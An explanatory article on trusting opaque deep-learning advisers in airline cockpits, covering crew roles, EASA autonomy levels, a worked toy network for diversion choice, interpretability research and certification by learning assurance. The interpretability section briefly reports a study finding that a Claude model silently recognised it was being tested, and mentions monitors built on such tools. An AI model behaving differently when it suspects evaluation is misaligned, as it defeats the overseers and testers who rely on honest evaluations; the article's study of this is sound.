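# Pilots and black-box AI advisers: how opaque deep learning affects trust and the division of work in the cockpit

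## How pilots share work today and what an AI adviser would add

An AI adviser on the flight deck gives pilots information, options or recommendations, while the pilots keep the decision. Researchers and companies are developing such systems for tasks as small as suggesting a radio frequency and as large as ranking airports after a failure in flight. Many of these systems use deep learning, in which a large neural network learns from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Pilots can see the network's inputs and outputs but cannot understand how it gets from one to the other, so engineers and regulators call it a black box.

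An adviser of this kind would join a crew of two people who already share their work under strict rules.

### Two pilots, two roles

Before each flight, the captain of an airliner decides whether the captain or the first officer will be the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft. The other becomes the pilot monitoring, who watches the flight path and the colleague's actions, handles the radio and reads the checklists. The two usually take turns, but the captain remains responsible for the safety of the flight in either role. SKYbrary's *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety, describes the cross-check of one pilot by the other as one of the most important reasons for having two pilots.

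The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 120-71B* (2017) gives airlines detailed advice on how to run this arrangement, much of which consists of talking. The pilot flying stays engaged with the flight path even when the autopilot is on. If another task would distract that pilot, the two swap roles aloud, one assigning control and the other accepting it, with a short briefing on the state of the aircraft. One pilot reads each checklist item and the other confirms it. Both verify the critical items, such as landing gear and flaps before landing. When one pilot programs the flight computers, the other independently confirms the entries. The pilot monitoring calls out any deviation they see and expects a correction. If two challenges bring no response or no correction, the pilot monitoring should consider taking over.

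Much of this works because each pilot knows what the other is trying to do. The UK CAA's *Best Practice in Pilot Monitoring* recommends that pilots state their intentions, for example that they will fly the descent at 200 knots. The other pilot can then check the airspeed against that number. The FAA wants pilots to check their instruments in a similar way, by bearing in mind that a display may be wrong and looking for other evidence that confirms or contradicts it.

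The system has two known weak points. The first is the authority gradient, the difference in standing that makes it hard for a junior pilot to challenge a senior one. When two Boeing 747s collided on the runway at Tenerife in 1977, killing 583 people, the investigation counted among the contributing factors a captain who overrode his crew's concerns. Air Pilots' *Effective Monitoring* (2025) traces many practical difficulties with monitoring to the gradient. Werfelman (2018), in *Role Playing*, reports an Australian study in which crews appeared to perform worse with the captain flying and the first officer monitoring, as one would expect if the gradient matters. The second weak point is attention. The FAA acknowledges that people are poor at watching for errors that rarely occur, and boredom or complacency can impair monitoring in quiet periods as well as busy ones. An AI adviser that is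 nearly always right would require pilots to watch for such rare errors.

### Rules that engineers wrote and behaviour that a network learned

Crews have worked with automation for decades. Engineers specified what a conventional autopilot does in each mode, then wrote code to match. Pilots can misunderstand automation even when it uses no machine learning, and the FAA lists incomplete or inaccurate understanding of autoflight modes among the barriers to good monitoring. But when a conventional autopilot does something odd, an engineer can trace the behavior to a rule in the specification.

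Developers build a learned system differently. The March 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) focuses on supervised learning, in which developers start with examples labelled with the right answers. The model produces an output for each example, a cost function measures how far that output is from the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make it more accurate. The developers then have to show that the model also performs well on examples it was not trained on.

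A conventional fuel warning, for example, might come on when the fuel in the tanks falls below an amount that an engineer chose, and the pilots' manual can give the figure. A network trained on records of past diversions might instead rank an airport low because of some combination of fuel, wind and runway length that no engineer chose and no manual could list.

EASA limits its guidance to models that developers freeze before approval, so such a network would not keep learning once in service. Its behaviour could still surprise a crew. EASA (2026) notes that the performance of learned systems depends heavily on data, that requirements may not fully describe their behaviour, and that the systems may be sensitive to changes in their operating environment.

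### Choosing where to land

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination, for instance because of a technical failure, a medical emergency or bad weather. Pilots see diversions as a task where AI might help, according to *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), a study by German university and institute researchers with a co-author at Airbus Defence and Space. Diversions are rare, but they are expensive and disrupt an airline's operations, and a poor choice can affect safety.

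Suppose a passenger shows signs of a stroke while the plane is over a thinly populated region. One airport is twenty minutes away, with a short, wet runway and no large hospital nearby. Another is thirty-five minutes away, with a long, dry runway and a city hospital, but thunderstorms are moving towards it. The plane has enough fuel to reach either airport, but perhaps not enough to attempt a landing at one and then fly to the other. The captain has to weigh landing fifteen minutes sooner against the quality of the care and the risk of the landing. If the problem were a brake failure instead, the hospital would hardly matter and the length of the runway might be the deciding factor.

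The facts crews need for such a choice are scattered across runway data, weather reports and NOTAMs, which are notices about abnormal conditions such as a closed runway or equipment out of service. Zhang and colleagues describe today's tools as often cumbersome and not integrated with one another. Many airlines therefore train crews to work through the problem in a fixed order. One widely used scheme, FOR-DEC, stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check, and the dash marks a pause for reflection before the crew commits. The UK CAA recommends a similar sequence, TDODAR, which begins with working out how much time there is.

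In normal flight, pilots also keep looking at the airports around them and keep a plan B ready, so the decision in an emergency is the end of a process that may have begun hours earlier. With this in mind, Zhang and colleagues built a research prototype that shows nearby airports on a map and in a table, with runway, weather and operational information, the flying time to each and the fuel that would remain on arrival. One version marks possible problems during normal flight, such as a wet runway, but makes no recommendations. In another, pilots select the type of emergency and the system recommends up to three airports.

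Unlike a black box, the prototype evaluates airports by preset criteria, such as a minimum amount of remaining fuel. Pilots can read these criteria at the head of each column and edit them. A deep network that ranked the same airports could fill the same table, but it would have no such criteria to display.

### Levels of AI, from background analysis to full authority

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they decide and do, and by how much authority stays with the human user. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The 2024 guidance runs from Level 1 to Level 3, and EASA's September 2026 summary adds a Level 0 below these.

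| Level | What the system does | Authority of the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision | No decision at stake | Software that sorts engine data in the background |
| 1A | Helps the pilot gather or analyse information | Full | A display that marks wet runways at nearby airports |
| 1B | Helps the pilot choose between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or changes |
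| 2A | Carries out actions, and makes some decisions, under the pilot's direction | Full | A system that continues to an automatic landing unless the pilot breaks off the approach |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision, and can redistribute tasks during the flight | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that talks with the pilot of an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person can override it when an alert makes this necessary | Limited | A system that flies drones while one operator watches the fleet |
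| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | An aircraft that flies with nobody overseeing it |

The examples from 1B to 3A come from EASA, and the other three are illustrations that fit its definitions. EASA's example for 3A involves drones with no pilot on board, which suggests that Level 3 is far from today's flight deck.

A diversion adviser could fall under several levels. The version of the prototype that only marks problems would be 1A, and the one that recommends airports would be 1B. If an adviser also reprogrammed the route and flew it once the captain had agreed, it would probably be 2A, because EASA places the automatic execution of a pilot's decision there. The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is less clear than it looks in the table, because a note in the same guidance also allows some automatic action at Level 1. EASA tells developers to assume the higher level when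 in doubt. The level doesn't change in flight, because it is based on the most that a system can do, even if the crew uses it for less.

The 2024 guidance calls Level 2 human-AI teaming and divides it into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, Level 2A, the system helps pilots reach a goal of their own. The division of tasks is set in advance and the system reports back on what it has done. Pilot and system do not need a shared picture of the situation, and communication hardly matters. In collaboration, Level 2B, which depends on communication, they work towards a common goal, share a picture of the situation and change the division of tasks as events require. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the system controls speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone.

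Two human pilots already collaborate in roughly this sense, since they hand tasks back and forth and tell each other what they intend. A Level 1B adviser does much less than a human colleague, but it can still influence the crew's decisions, because a system can show only some of the possible options and still count as Level 1B. For example, a captain is unlikely to choose an airport that the system doesn't show.

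EASA is still revising this scheme. In June 2026 it released a draft third issue of its guidance (EASA, 2026), open for comment until 12 August, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The main definitions seem to be unchanged, but the labels are different. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports the same split between cooperation and collaboration but applies the term human-AI teaming to Level 2B alone. EASA's announcement is consistent with this, as it calls Level 2 "human-AI cooperation and collaboration", while the 2024 text called it "human-AI teaming". In September EASA still described the third issue as proposed, so the 2024 wording is the last settled version.

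### What exists at the end of 2026

No certified deep-learning adviser appears to have entered ordinary airline service by the end of 2026, although regulators have written a lot about AI advisers and researchers have built many models. In its AI roadmap of May 2023, EASA wrote that certification projects were already using its guidance through special conditions, which are extra requirements for novel features that existing rules do not cover. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that in October 2024 the head of EASA's AI programme, Guillaume Soudain, said the framework would make it possible to certify a first Level 1 system in 2025. His statement does not show that a certification followed. Almost two years later, EASA listed assistance to aircrew among the applications that were "already being explored" and named no approved system.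 It remains possible that a system was approved with little publicity.

FOR-DEC AI, a demonstration cockpit system from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, was among ten finalists chosen from fifty entries in an aviation AI competition at an EASA conference in Cologne in September 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), it helps crews organise information, compare options and identify what remains uncertain. Conference visitors voted on the medals, so a place in the final is not evidence of airworthiness.

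Research on AI in aviation is broad, and only part of it concerns advice. In *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence*, Yiu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 175 studies that had built or applied an AI model for aviation safety. Of these, 54 were about accidents and incidents, and 59 assessed the people at work, for example by estimating a pilot's workload or fatigue from brain signals or eye movements. The other 62 dealt with systems meant to make operations safer, including those for landing safety, those that warn or advise operators, and virtual co-pilots.

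Level 2 systems look even further off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect to approve any before 2035. That date is secondhand and may change. For the coming years, the realistic case is therefore a Level 1 adviser, with two pilots in the cockpit and the captain making the decisions.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that it considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation. Kairós says that its software is intended to let the crew trace the software's reasoning, according to Ryan.

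The diversion for the stroke patient shows why reasons matter to a crew. If the first officer proposes the farther airport because the nearer runway is wet, and the captain has just heard on the radio that it has dried, both pilots know that the reason no longer holds. If a deep network ranks the farther airport first, the captain has the same fresh report but cannot tell whether the ranking came from the wet runway, the hospital or some quirk of the training data. The crew can work through the whole problem again, which uses up the time the adviser was supposed to save, or accept or reject the ranking without knowing the reasons for it. What does a pilot lose when they cannot follow a teammate's reasons, and can anything else make up for the loss?

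## Why a deep network's recommendation is hard to trace

The captain with the stroke patient could not tell why a deep network had ranked the farther airport first. A network small enough to work through on paper shows why such a recommendation is hard to trace.

### A network with eight weights

In another example, a flight has two airports within reach. The network scores each airport on three inputs: the fuel left on landing, in tens of minutes of flying; the crosswind, in tens of knots; and the runway margin, the length of runway beyond what the aircraft needs to stop, in hundreds of metres. Landing at airport A would leave 60 minutes of fuel, with a 10-knot crosswind and 300 metres of margin, so its inputs are 6, 1 and 3. Airport B is farther away. Landing there would leave 45 minutes of fuel, with a 14-knot crosswind but 900 metres of margin, so its inputs are 4.5, 1.4 and 9.

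Between the inputs and the score sit two hidden units. Each one multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. If the total is negative, the unit outputs zero. The weights here are made up, whereas in a real network the training algorithm sets them:

- Unit 1 = fuel − 2 × crosswind + 0.5 × margin
- Unit 2 = 6 × crosswind − fuel − 0.5 × margin
- Score = unit 1 − unit 2

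| | Fuel | Crosswind | Margin | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport A | 6 | 1.0 | 3 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Airport B, 14 knots | 4.5 | 1.4 | 9 | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Airport B, 16 knots | 4.5 | 1.6 | 9 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 5.2 |

When the crosswind at B is 14 knots, the network recommends B over A, by 6.2 to 5.5. When the crosswind rises to 16 knots, B's score falls to 5.2 while A's stays at 5.5, so the network recommends A. Unit 1 alone would have lowered B's score only to 5.8, keeping B ahead. The ranking changes because unit 2, whose output is zero at 14 knots, starts to lower B's score at 15.

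The crosswind at which unit 2 starts to count depends on fuel and runway length. At A it would be 12.5 knots, not 15. Every extra ten minutes of fuel raises it by about 1.7 knots, and every extra 100 metres of runway raises it by about 0.8 knots. This makes it misleading to call unit 2 a crosswind alarm, because the crosswind limits pilots know don't rise with the fuel in the tanks.

An engineer might instead write a rule that rejects any airport where the aircraft would land with less than 30 minutes of fuel. Like the network, this rule can flip on a small change, since an airport passes at 31 minutes and fails at 29. But the 30 comes from a known requirement, and anyone who wants more caution can raise it to 40 and know exactly which airports will drop out. If the engineer changed the 6 in the network's unit 2 to a 5, some airports' scores would rise and others would stay the same, depending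 on all three inputs, and no existing requirement would settle whether 5 is better.

Anyone with the weights of a black-box network can check every multiplication, but they lack a link between its intermediate values and anything a pilot or engineer has named.

With two units, a patient person can work out such a link afterwards, as in the 15-knot calculation. Two units have four combinations of on and off, and each further unit doubles that number. Forty units have about a trillion combinations, although real inputs would not reach all of them. A deep network also feeds the outputs of one layer of units into the next, and it has millions or billions of weights, while the two-unit network has eight. EASA attributes the black-box problem to both the complexity and the nature of learned models, which make them harder to verify than rule-based software.

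### Why size is only part of the problem

A small network can be opaque too, for reasons that have little to do with the number of weights.

No single part of the toy network deals with fuel. Both units combine it with crosswind and runway, which researchers call a distributed representation. In a conventional program, an engineer could remove the influence of fuel by finding the lines that mention it, but here every unit would need changing. In large networks, a single unit, or neuron, can also serve several purposes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a language model that helps to produce the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

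A network can also learn correlations instead of causes, because training rewards any pattern that predicts the right label. Suppose developers train an adviser on past diversions and label each one with the airport the crew chose. Crews may often have chosen airports where the airline had mechanics and spare staff. The network could then learn to favour company bases, and it would still do well in testing if the test records came from the same airline. The flaw might only become apparent when the nearest base had a short, wet runway. Anyone reading a written rule to prefer company bases would notice it, but a network could spread the same preference over thousands of weights. EASA lists finding such biases among the reasons developers need explanations.

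A network can give a high score to a wrong answer when conditions differ from those it was trained for. For example, Airport C might leave 80 minutes of fuel and have no crosswind, but have a runway 200 metres shorter than the aircraft needs. Its inputs are 8, 0 and −2. Unit 1 comes to 7 and unit 2 to zero, so C scores 7.0 and beats both A and B. If every airport in the training data had enough runway, the network had no examples from which to learn that a negative margin rules an airport out.

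Developers often convert scores into percentages with a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Between C and A, it would give C 82%. This figure only compares the two scores and doesn't measure how unlike the training data the input is, but a pilot could easily read it as 82% certainty that C is the better choice. Engineers can add a check that rejects any negative margin, but they can only write such checks for the oddities they think of.

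Retraining can also change what the hidden units mean. An approved model may stay frozen in service, but its developer can later train and submit a new version. Even in the toy network, doubling all the weights that go into unit 1 and halving its weight in the score would leave every airport's score unchanged, but unit 1's value for Airport B would rise from 6.2 to 12.4.

Real retraining changes more than the scale. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce networks with different weights but similar accuracy. Those networks may disagree about an airport that was not in the training data. An engineer who had worked out what unit 2 did in the old version would have to start again, and crews who were used to how the old version behaved could not assume that the new one would behave the same way.

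### Opaque to whom?

A network can be opaque to one person and clear enough for another. EASA distinguishes four groups who need explanations: developers, people who approve the system, users such as flight crew, and people who analyse afterwards what it did, such as accident investigators. Developers and investigators tend to want a very detailed view of the inner workings, while users want information that suits their task. EASA notes that details very useful to a developer may mean nothing to a user.

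Each of them would have a different question about the flip from B to A. The designer would want to know whether unit 2 should start contributing at 15 knots and, if not, how to correct it. Designers have the weights and the training data, and may have months to study them.

A certifier cares less about this one change in ranking than about every ranking the network could produce in the conditions where airlines will use it. Even a perfect explanation of why A overtook B would give almost no evidence about how the network would rank the next pair of airports.

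The pilot needs to know, within seconds, that the crosswind at B made the difference and that the network is using a figure of 16 knots. The crew can then compare that figure with the latest report, which the network's weights would not help them do. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025), a study of the problems that developers of aviation assistants face, warns that too much information can overwhelm users and notes that an explanation does not necessarily reflect how the system reached its decision. A pilot could therefore get a clear sentence about crosswind even though crosswind was not the reason for the ranking (see the later section on explanations).

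Some pilots might not need reasons if they knew the system well enough. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, which is about military systems, Wood (2026) argues that trust often depends more on familiarity than on technical knowledge. Pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Wood suggests that people who work with a machine every day likewise develop a feel for when something is off. This is a fair objection to the idea that pilots must be able to see inside an adviser, since they cannot see inside each other's heads either. But it applies better to advisers that pilots use often. A crew might use a radio-frequency adviser several times on every flight and soon learn where it goes wrong. Diversions are rare, so most pilots would have little chance to develop a feel for a diversion adviser outside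 the simulator.

After an event, investigators need to know which version of the network was on board, what inputs it received and what the crew saw. EASA's framework includes data recording for this purpose and for monitoring the system in service. If the recording is complete, investigators can run the frozen network again and get the same ranking. That would show whether the fault lay in the network, the display or a sensor that supplied the wrong wind speed. It would not explain why training produced a network that treats 16 knots so differently from 14.

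A remedy for one group can therefore fail to help another. For example, a good recorder doesn't help the captain during the flight, and a one-line reason on the display is of little use to the certifier.

### What researchers could read by late 2026

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network's parts produce its behaviour. Their tools are mainly useful to designers, though certifiers and investigators might benefit later. Most of this work is on language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, rather than networks that rank options from a few measurements. The AI company Anthropic introduced its research in the field on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

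Early researchers who looked at single neurons were often discouraged. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Many researchers then stopped reading neurons directly and trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed activity into cleaner components, which they studied instead.

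In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that this detour was largely unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, thinks the field misread the early evidence. In preliminary checks of one language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The matter is not settled, as The Information's headline *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* shows.

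In a more detailed Goodfire study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another language model each time it ran. The model's loss, a standard measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%, so the model seems to rely mostly on a small share of its neurons for any given input. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. Given such a description, a second model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, a simulation based on the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

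Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to the fact. A representation distributed across many neurons can therefore still be readable, at least in a language model.

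These results weaken the strongest claims about black boxes, because the values in the middle of a large network often represent something a person can name. This might not hold for a network that ranks airports, because language models learn from text, which is full of concepts people already have words for. A network that learns from fuel, wind and runway figures may be less likely to form such units, and mixtures like those in the toy example are at least as plausible.

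Even a correctly labelled unit may not have caused a particular output. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a language model the colour of grass, and two internal components that seemed to be about green were active. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, but suppressing the other had no effect because that component mainly dealt with numerical colour codes in software.

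The researchers then tested whether an AI model could pick out the component that mattered from ten groups of similar-looking ones. They scored its rankings from 0 (perfect) to 1, where guessing would score 0.5. Given only examples of what activated each component, the model scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. With information about what the components connected to, it scored 0.355 at best. An investigator who found a "wet runway" component active during a diversion would face the same problem, because the network's recommendation might have depended on something else.

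Plausible explanations can also be entirely false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper proposes treating each explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against alternatives. This seems a sensible minimum for a certifier, because a method that produces equally convincing explanations for an untrained network gives little reason to trust its explanation of a trained one.

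Two leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Google DeepMind's team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems by December 2025. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

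Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The amount of detail may be one reason. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Lindsey also writes that understanding models is urgent, because newer ones do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading their output, and because companies need to find out why their systems have misbehaved.

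Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has worked better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The two copies are trained together, because a description from which the numbers can be recovered must carry much of the same information. Using this method, the researchers found cases in which a Claude model had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

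The method would suit some cockpit systems better than others because it starts from copies of the model under study, which must be able to generate text. It might work on a virtual co-pilot built from a language model, but a network that only takes in numbers and puts out scores could not produce such descriptions. The training also rewards recovering the numbers and does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Designers have time to run such checks before a system enters service, but a crew dealing with a sick passenger does not have time to run them during the flight.

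## Certifying a system that cannot be traced line by line

A regulator has to decide whether airlines may fly with a neural network. For ordinary software, developers can show the regulator records that trace each line of code to a requirement. They cannot do this for a trained network, so regulators and standards bodies are working out what evidence could replace those records.

### How developers check ordinary airborne software

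Developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, a guideline that the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. Engineers assign each function to one of five levels based on the harm a failure could do, and the level determines the amount of work. The levels are A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) and E (no effect on safety).

Suppose a conventional diversion program must flag every airport where the aircraft would land with less than 30 minutes of fuel. Engineers turn this into a more detailed requirement that the program subtract the fuel for the route from the fuel on board, convert the remainder to minutes and compare it with 30. A programmer writes the code. Testers work from the requirement, not from the code, and check that the program flags 29 minutes but not 30 or 31. The developers record the links from requirement to code to test, so that anyone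 can follow them in either direction.

Following the links backwards exposes code that nobody asked for. Suppose the programmer has added a few lines that move company bases up the list. No requirement mentions company bases, so the tests don't include one and those lines never run during testing. At Level C and above, developers have to measure which code their tests run, so they would find the gap. They must then write and test the missing requirement, or delete the lines if they serve no purpose. They may keep code they have deliberately switched off, such as an option for another airline, if they can show that it won't run by accident.

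None of this proves that the requirement is a good one, but anyone who doubts it knows where to find it.

### Where the links break

An engineer would learn very little from applying the same method to the two-unit network that ranked airports A and B. Its code only has to multiply, add and replace negative totals with zero. Two tests of Airport B, with crosswinds of 14 and 16 knots, would run every line. By that measure the testing would be complete, even though nobody had checked how the network ranks any other airport. A network with millions of weights repeats much the same operations, so a handful of tests could cover its code too. If it had learned to favour company bases, the preference would be in its weights, so checking for unused lines of code would not reveal it.

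The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, says that traceability breaks between the requirements and the detailed design. Engineers can still write requirements for the whole system and check that the onboard computer runs the trained model correctly. But they cannot derive the weights from the requirements or show, weight by weight, that the model meets them, which is why the FAA writes that "those links are broken". Failure analysis is also harder, because engineers may be unable to list in advance the odd ways a network could behave.

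SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. A presentation on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrasts software that people design for other people to read with a low-level design that a machine develops. It describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Developers would therefore have to show that the model makes few enough errors, even though they could not give a reason for each part of it.

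### Learning assurance starts with the conditions of use

EASA's substitute for line-by-line tracing is called learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as everything a developer does to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the model reaches the required performance with sufficient confidence. Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes the diagram a W. Developers prepare data, train a model and verify it, then build the model into the aircraft's software and verify it again.

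Developers first describe who will use the system, for what, and how the users and the system will divide the tasks. The description includes scenarios outside the conditions the system is designed for. The developers use it to derive the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the learned part has to work. EASA uses a separate term, operational domain, for the conditions of the whole system. The operational design domain is more detailed because it determines what data the developers need. It gives the range of each input and how often different values occur.

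For the diversion network, the domain might include 20 to 180 minutes of fuel on landing, crosswinds of up to 35 knots and runway margins from zero to 2,500 metres. Writing down these ranges would help developers address the error with Airport C, which the network ranked first although its runway was 200 metres too short. Once they notice that the margins start at zero, they can either add examples of runways that are too short or have ordinary software remove such airports before the network ranks the rest.

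A domain is complete only if it omits nothing relevant to safety, as Werner and colleagues note in their 2025 preprint. If the developers overlook a condition, such as the runway surface, the network could pass every later check and still treat ice like dry asphalt.

### Showing that the data are good enough

The developers next have to show that their data are complete and representative. Complete data cover the whole domain, while representative data contain each condition about as often as crews will meet it. These aims can conflict, because a representative sample of past diversions would contain very few strong crosswinds on short runways, where a bad recommendation could do the most harm.

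Coverage also becomes much harder with every additional input. If the developers split each of the toy network's three inputs into five ranges, there are 125 combinations, and they could probably find an example of each. With ten inputs, there are almost ten million combinations. No airline has records of that many diversions, so the developers would have to simulate most cases or argue that many combinations don't matter.

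EASA told Halldale that organisations will also have to track where data came from, control their quality and keep the data sets independent. For example, two flights might divert to the same airport on the same stormy afternoon. If developers put one in the training data and the other in the test data, the network would be tested on a case very close to one it had already learned, and its result would look too good.

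Independent data sets from the same airline can still share a bias, such as a preference for diverting to company bases, so testing on another airline's diversions would be better. The labels are also less certain than in many other uses of machine learning. People can agree on whether a photograph shows a runway, but the airport a crew chose was not necessarily the best one.

With good records of the data, an engineer can trace an approved version of the network to the data sets and training settings used to produce it, but still can't trace a single ranking to the examples that decided it.

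### Training and testing the model

The developers document the network's design and training settings, train it and freeze the weights. The computer on the aircraft may store those weights with fewer decimal places than the training computers, so the developers have to check that the installed version gives the same answers. Rounding would hardly matter in the toy example, where B led A by 0.7 points at 14 knots, but it could reverse the order of two airports that were 0.01 apart.

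Tests have to show that the network generalises to new cases. Suppose the developers run 3,000 independent test cases and experts find no unacceptable recommendations. If the true rate of unacceptable recommendations were one in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, as long as the test cases resemble those in service. To claim a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, they would need about three million cases with no unacceptable recommendations.

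This figure is an average over the domain. If only 30 of the 3,000 cases had a short, wet runway, the error rate in those conditions could be almost 10% by the same calculation.

The developers also test robustness, to make sure that small disturbances don't cause harmful changes in the output. In the toy network, B's score falls by 0.2 points per knot of crosswind up to 15 knots and by 0.8 points per knot above that, so A overtakes B at about 15.6 knots. The network therefore ranks B first at a reported 15 knots but A first at 16, a difference that a gust could easily cause. A tester might vary the wind by three knots in each test case and count how often the order changes. Some changes are reasonable, so the developers must decide beforehand which ones they will accept.

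EASA sets objectives of this kind but, as Werner and colleagues point out, does not specify the tools or methods for meeting them. Their own framework helps developers derive a design domain from a description of the system, and they tried it on a collision avoidance system. They say it meets only some of EASA's objectives and would not be enough for a complete safety case. The MLEAP research project has studied methods for measuring generalisation, robustness and data quality, which EASA considers central to making AI assurance practicable.

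### Monitoring the system in service

In service, the system can meet conditions that the tests missed, so it also needs checks that run during the flight. One check compares the inputs with the design domain. Airport C, with its margin of −200 metres, would fail this check, and the display could show a warning instead of a score. But a check that tests each value separately would accept 20 minutes of fuel, a 35-knot crosswind and no spare runway, because each value is just within its limit, even if no training case combined them. A more elaborate monitor can estimate how far an input is from the training data, though someone has to choose the distance at which it raises an alarm.

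Another check uses the network's confidence in its output. This figure is useful only if developers have calibrated it, so that about 80% of recommendations made with 80% confidence are acceptable. The 82% that softmax gave Airport C over Airport A was not calibrated in this way. Even a calibrated figure describes a group of cases rather than any single recommendation, and it may be wrong for inputs unlike those used in calibration.

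Either check can leave a crew without advice. No advice is better than a confident wrong answer, but this is most likely to happen in an unusual emergency, when the crew would most welcome help. One response is run-time assurance, in which a monitor switches from the learned component to a simpler backup when something looks wrong. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work from 2021 to 2024, assessed this approach and recommended more research on real-time monitoring. For a diversion adviser, the backup could be a plain table of airports with their weather, runways and fuel on arrival.

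Operators also have to watch for slower changes. According to Halldale, EASA wants organisations to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. For example, an airline that buys longer-range aircraft might gradually start operating outside the conditions in the training data. But the performance of a diversion adviser is hard to measure, because each flight lands at only one airport and nobody finds out whether another would have been better.

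### Explanations for developers and records for investigators

Test results can show that a network fails in certain conditions without showing why, so EASA also expects explainability. Its 2024 guidance covers explanations during development and after operations in the chapter on AI assurance. It places operational explainability, the information pilots get during flight, under human factors.

Developers might test for the company-base bias by changing only whether the airline has a base at a given airport and checking whether that airport's score changes. If it does, they have found the bias without understanding every weight.

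EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to keep traceable records to support investigations and oversight. Investigators could use the recorded software version and inputs to replay a recommendation, then change one input at a time to see, for example, whether the network would have chosen the nearer airport if its runway had been dry. They would also want the time of each weather report, any warnings from the monitors, the scores for airports that the display left out, and what the crew did with the recommendation.

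Some of these records describe the pilots as well as the software. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that pilots' data must be protected from punitive and commercial use, and that others should use the data only with the pilots' collective consent. An airline would therefore have to negotiate with its crews before studying how often they reject the adviser's recommendations.

### The rules at the end of 2026

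Most of these requirements are still guidance or proposals. EASA wrote in 2024 that its guidance was not yet definitive, though the agency can apply it to an individual project through a document called a certification review item.

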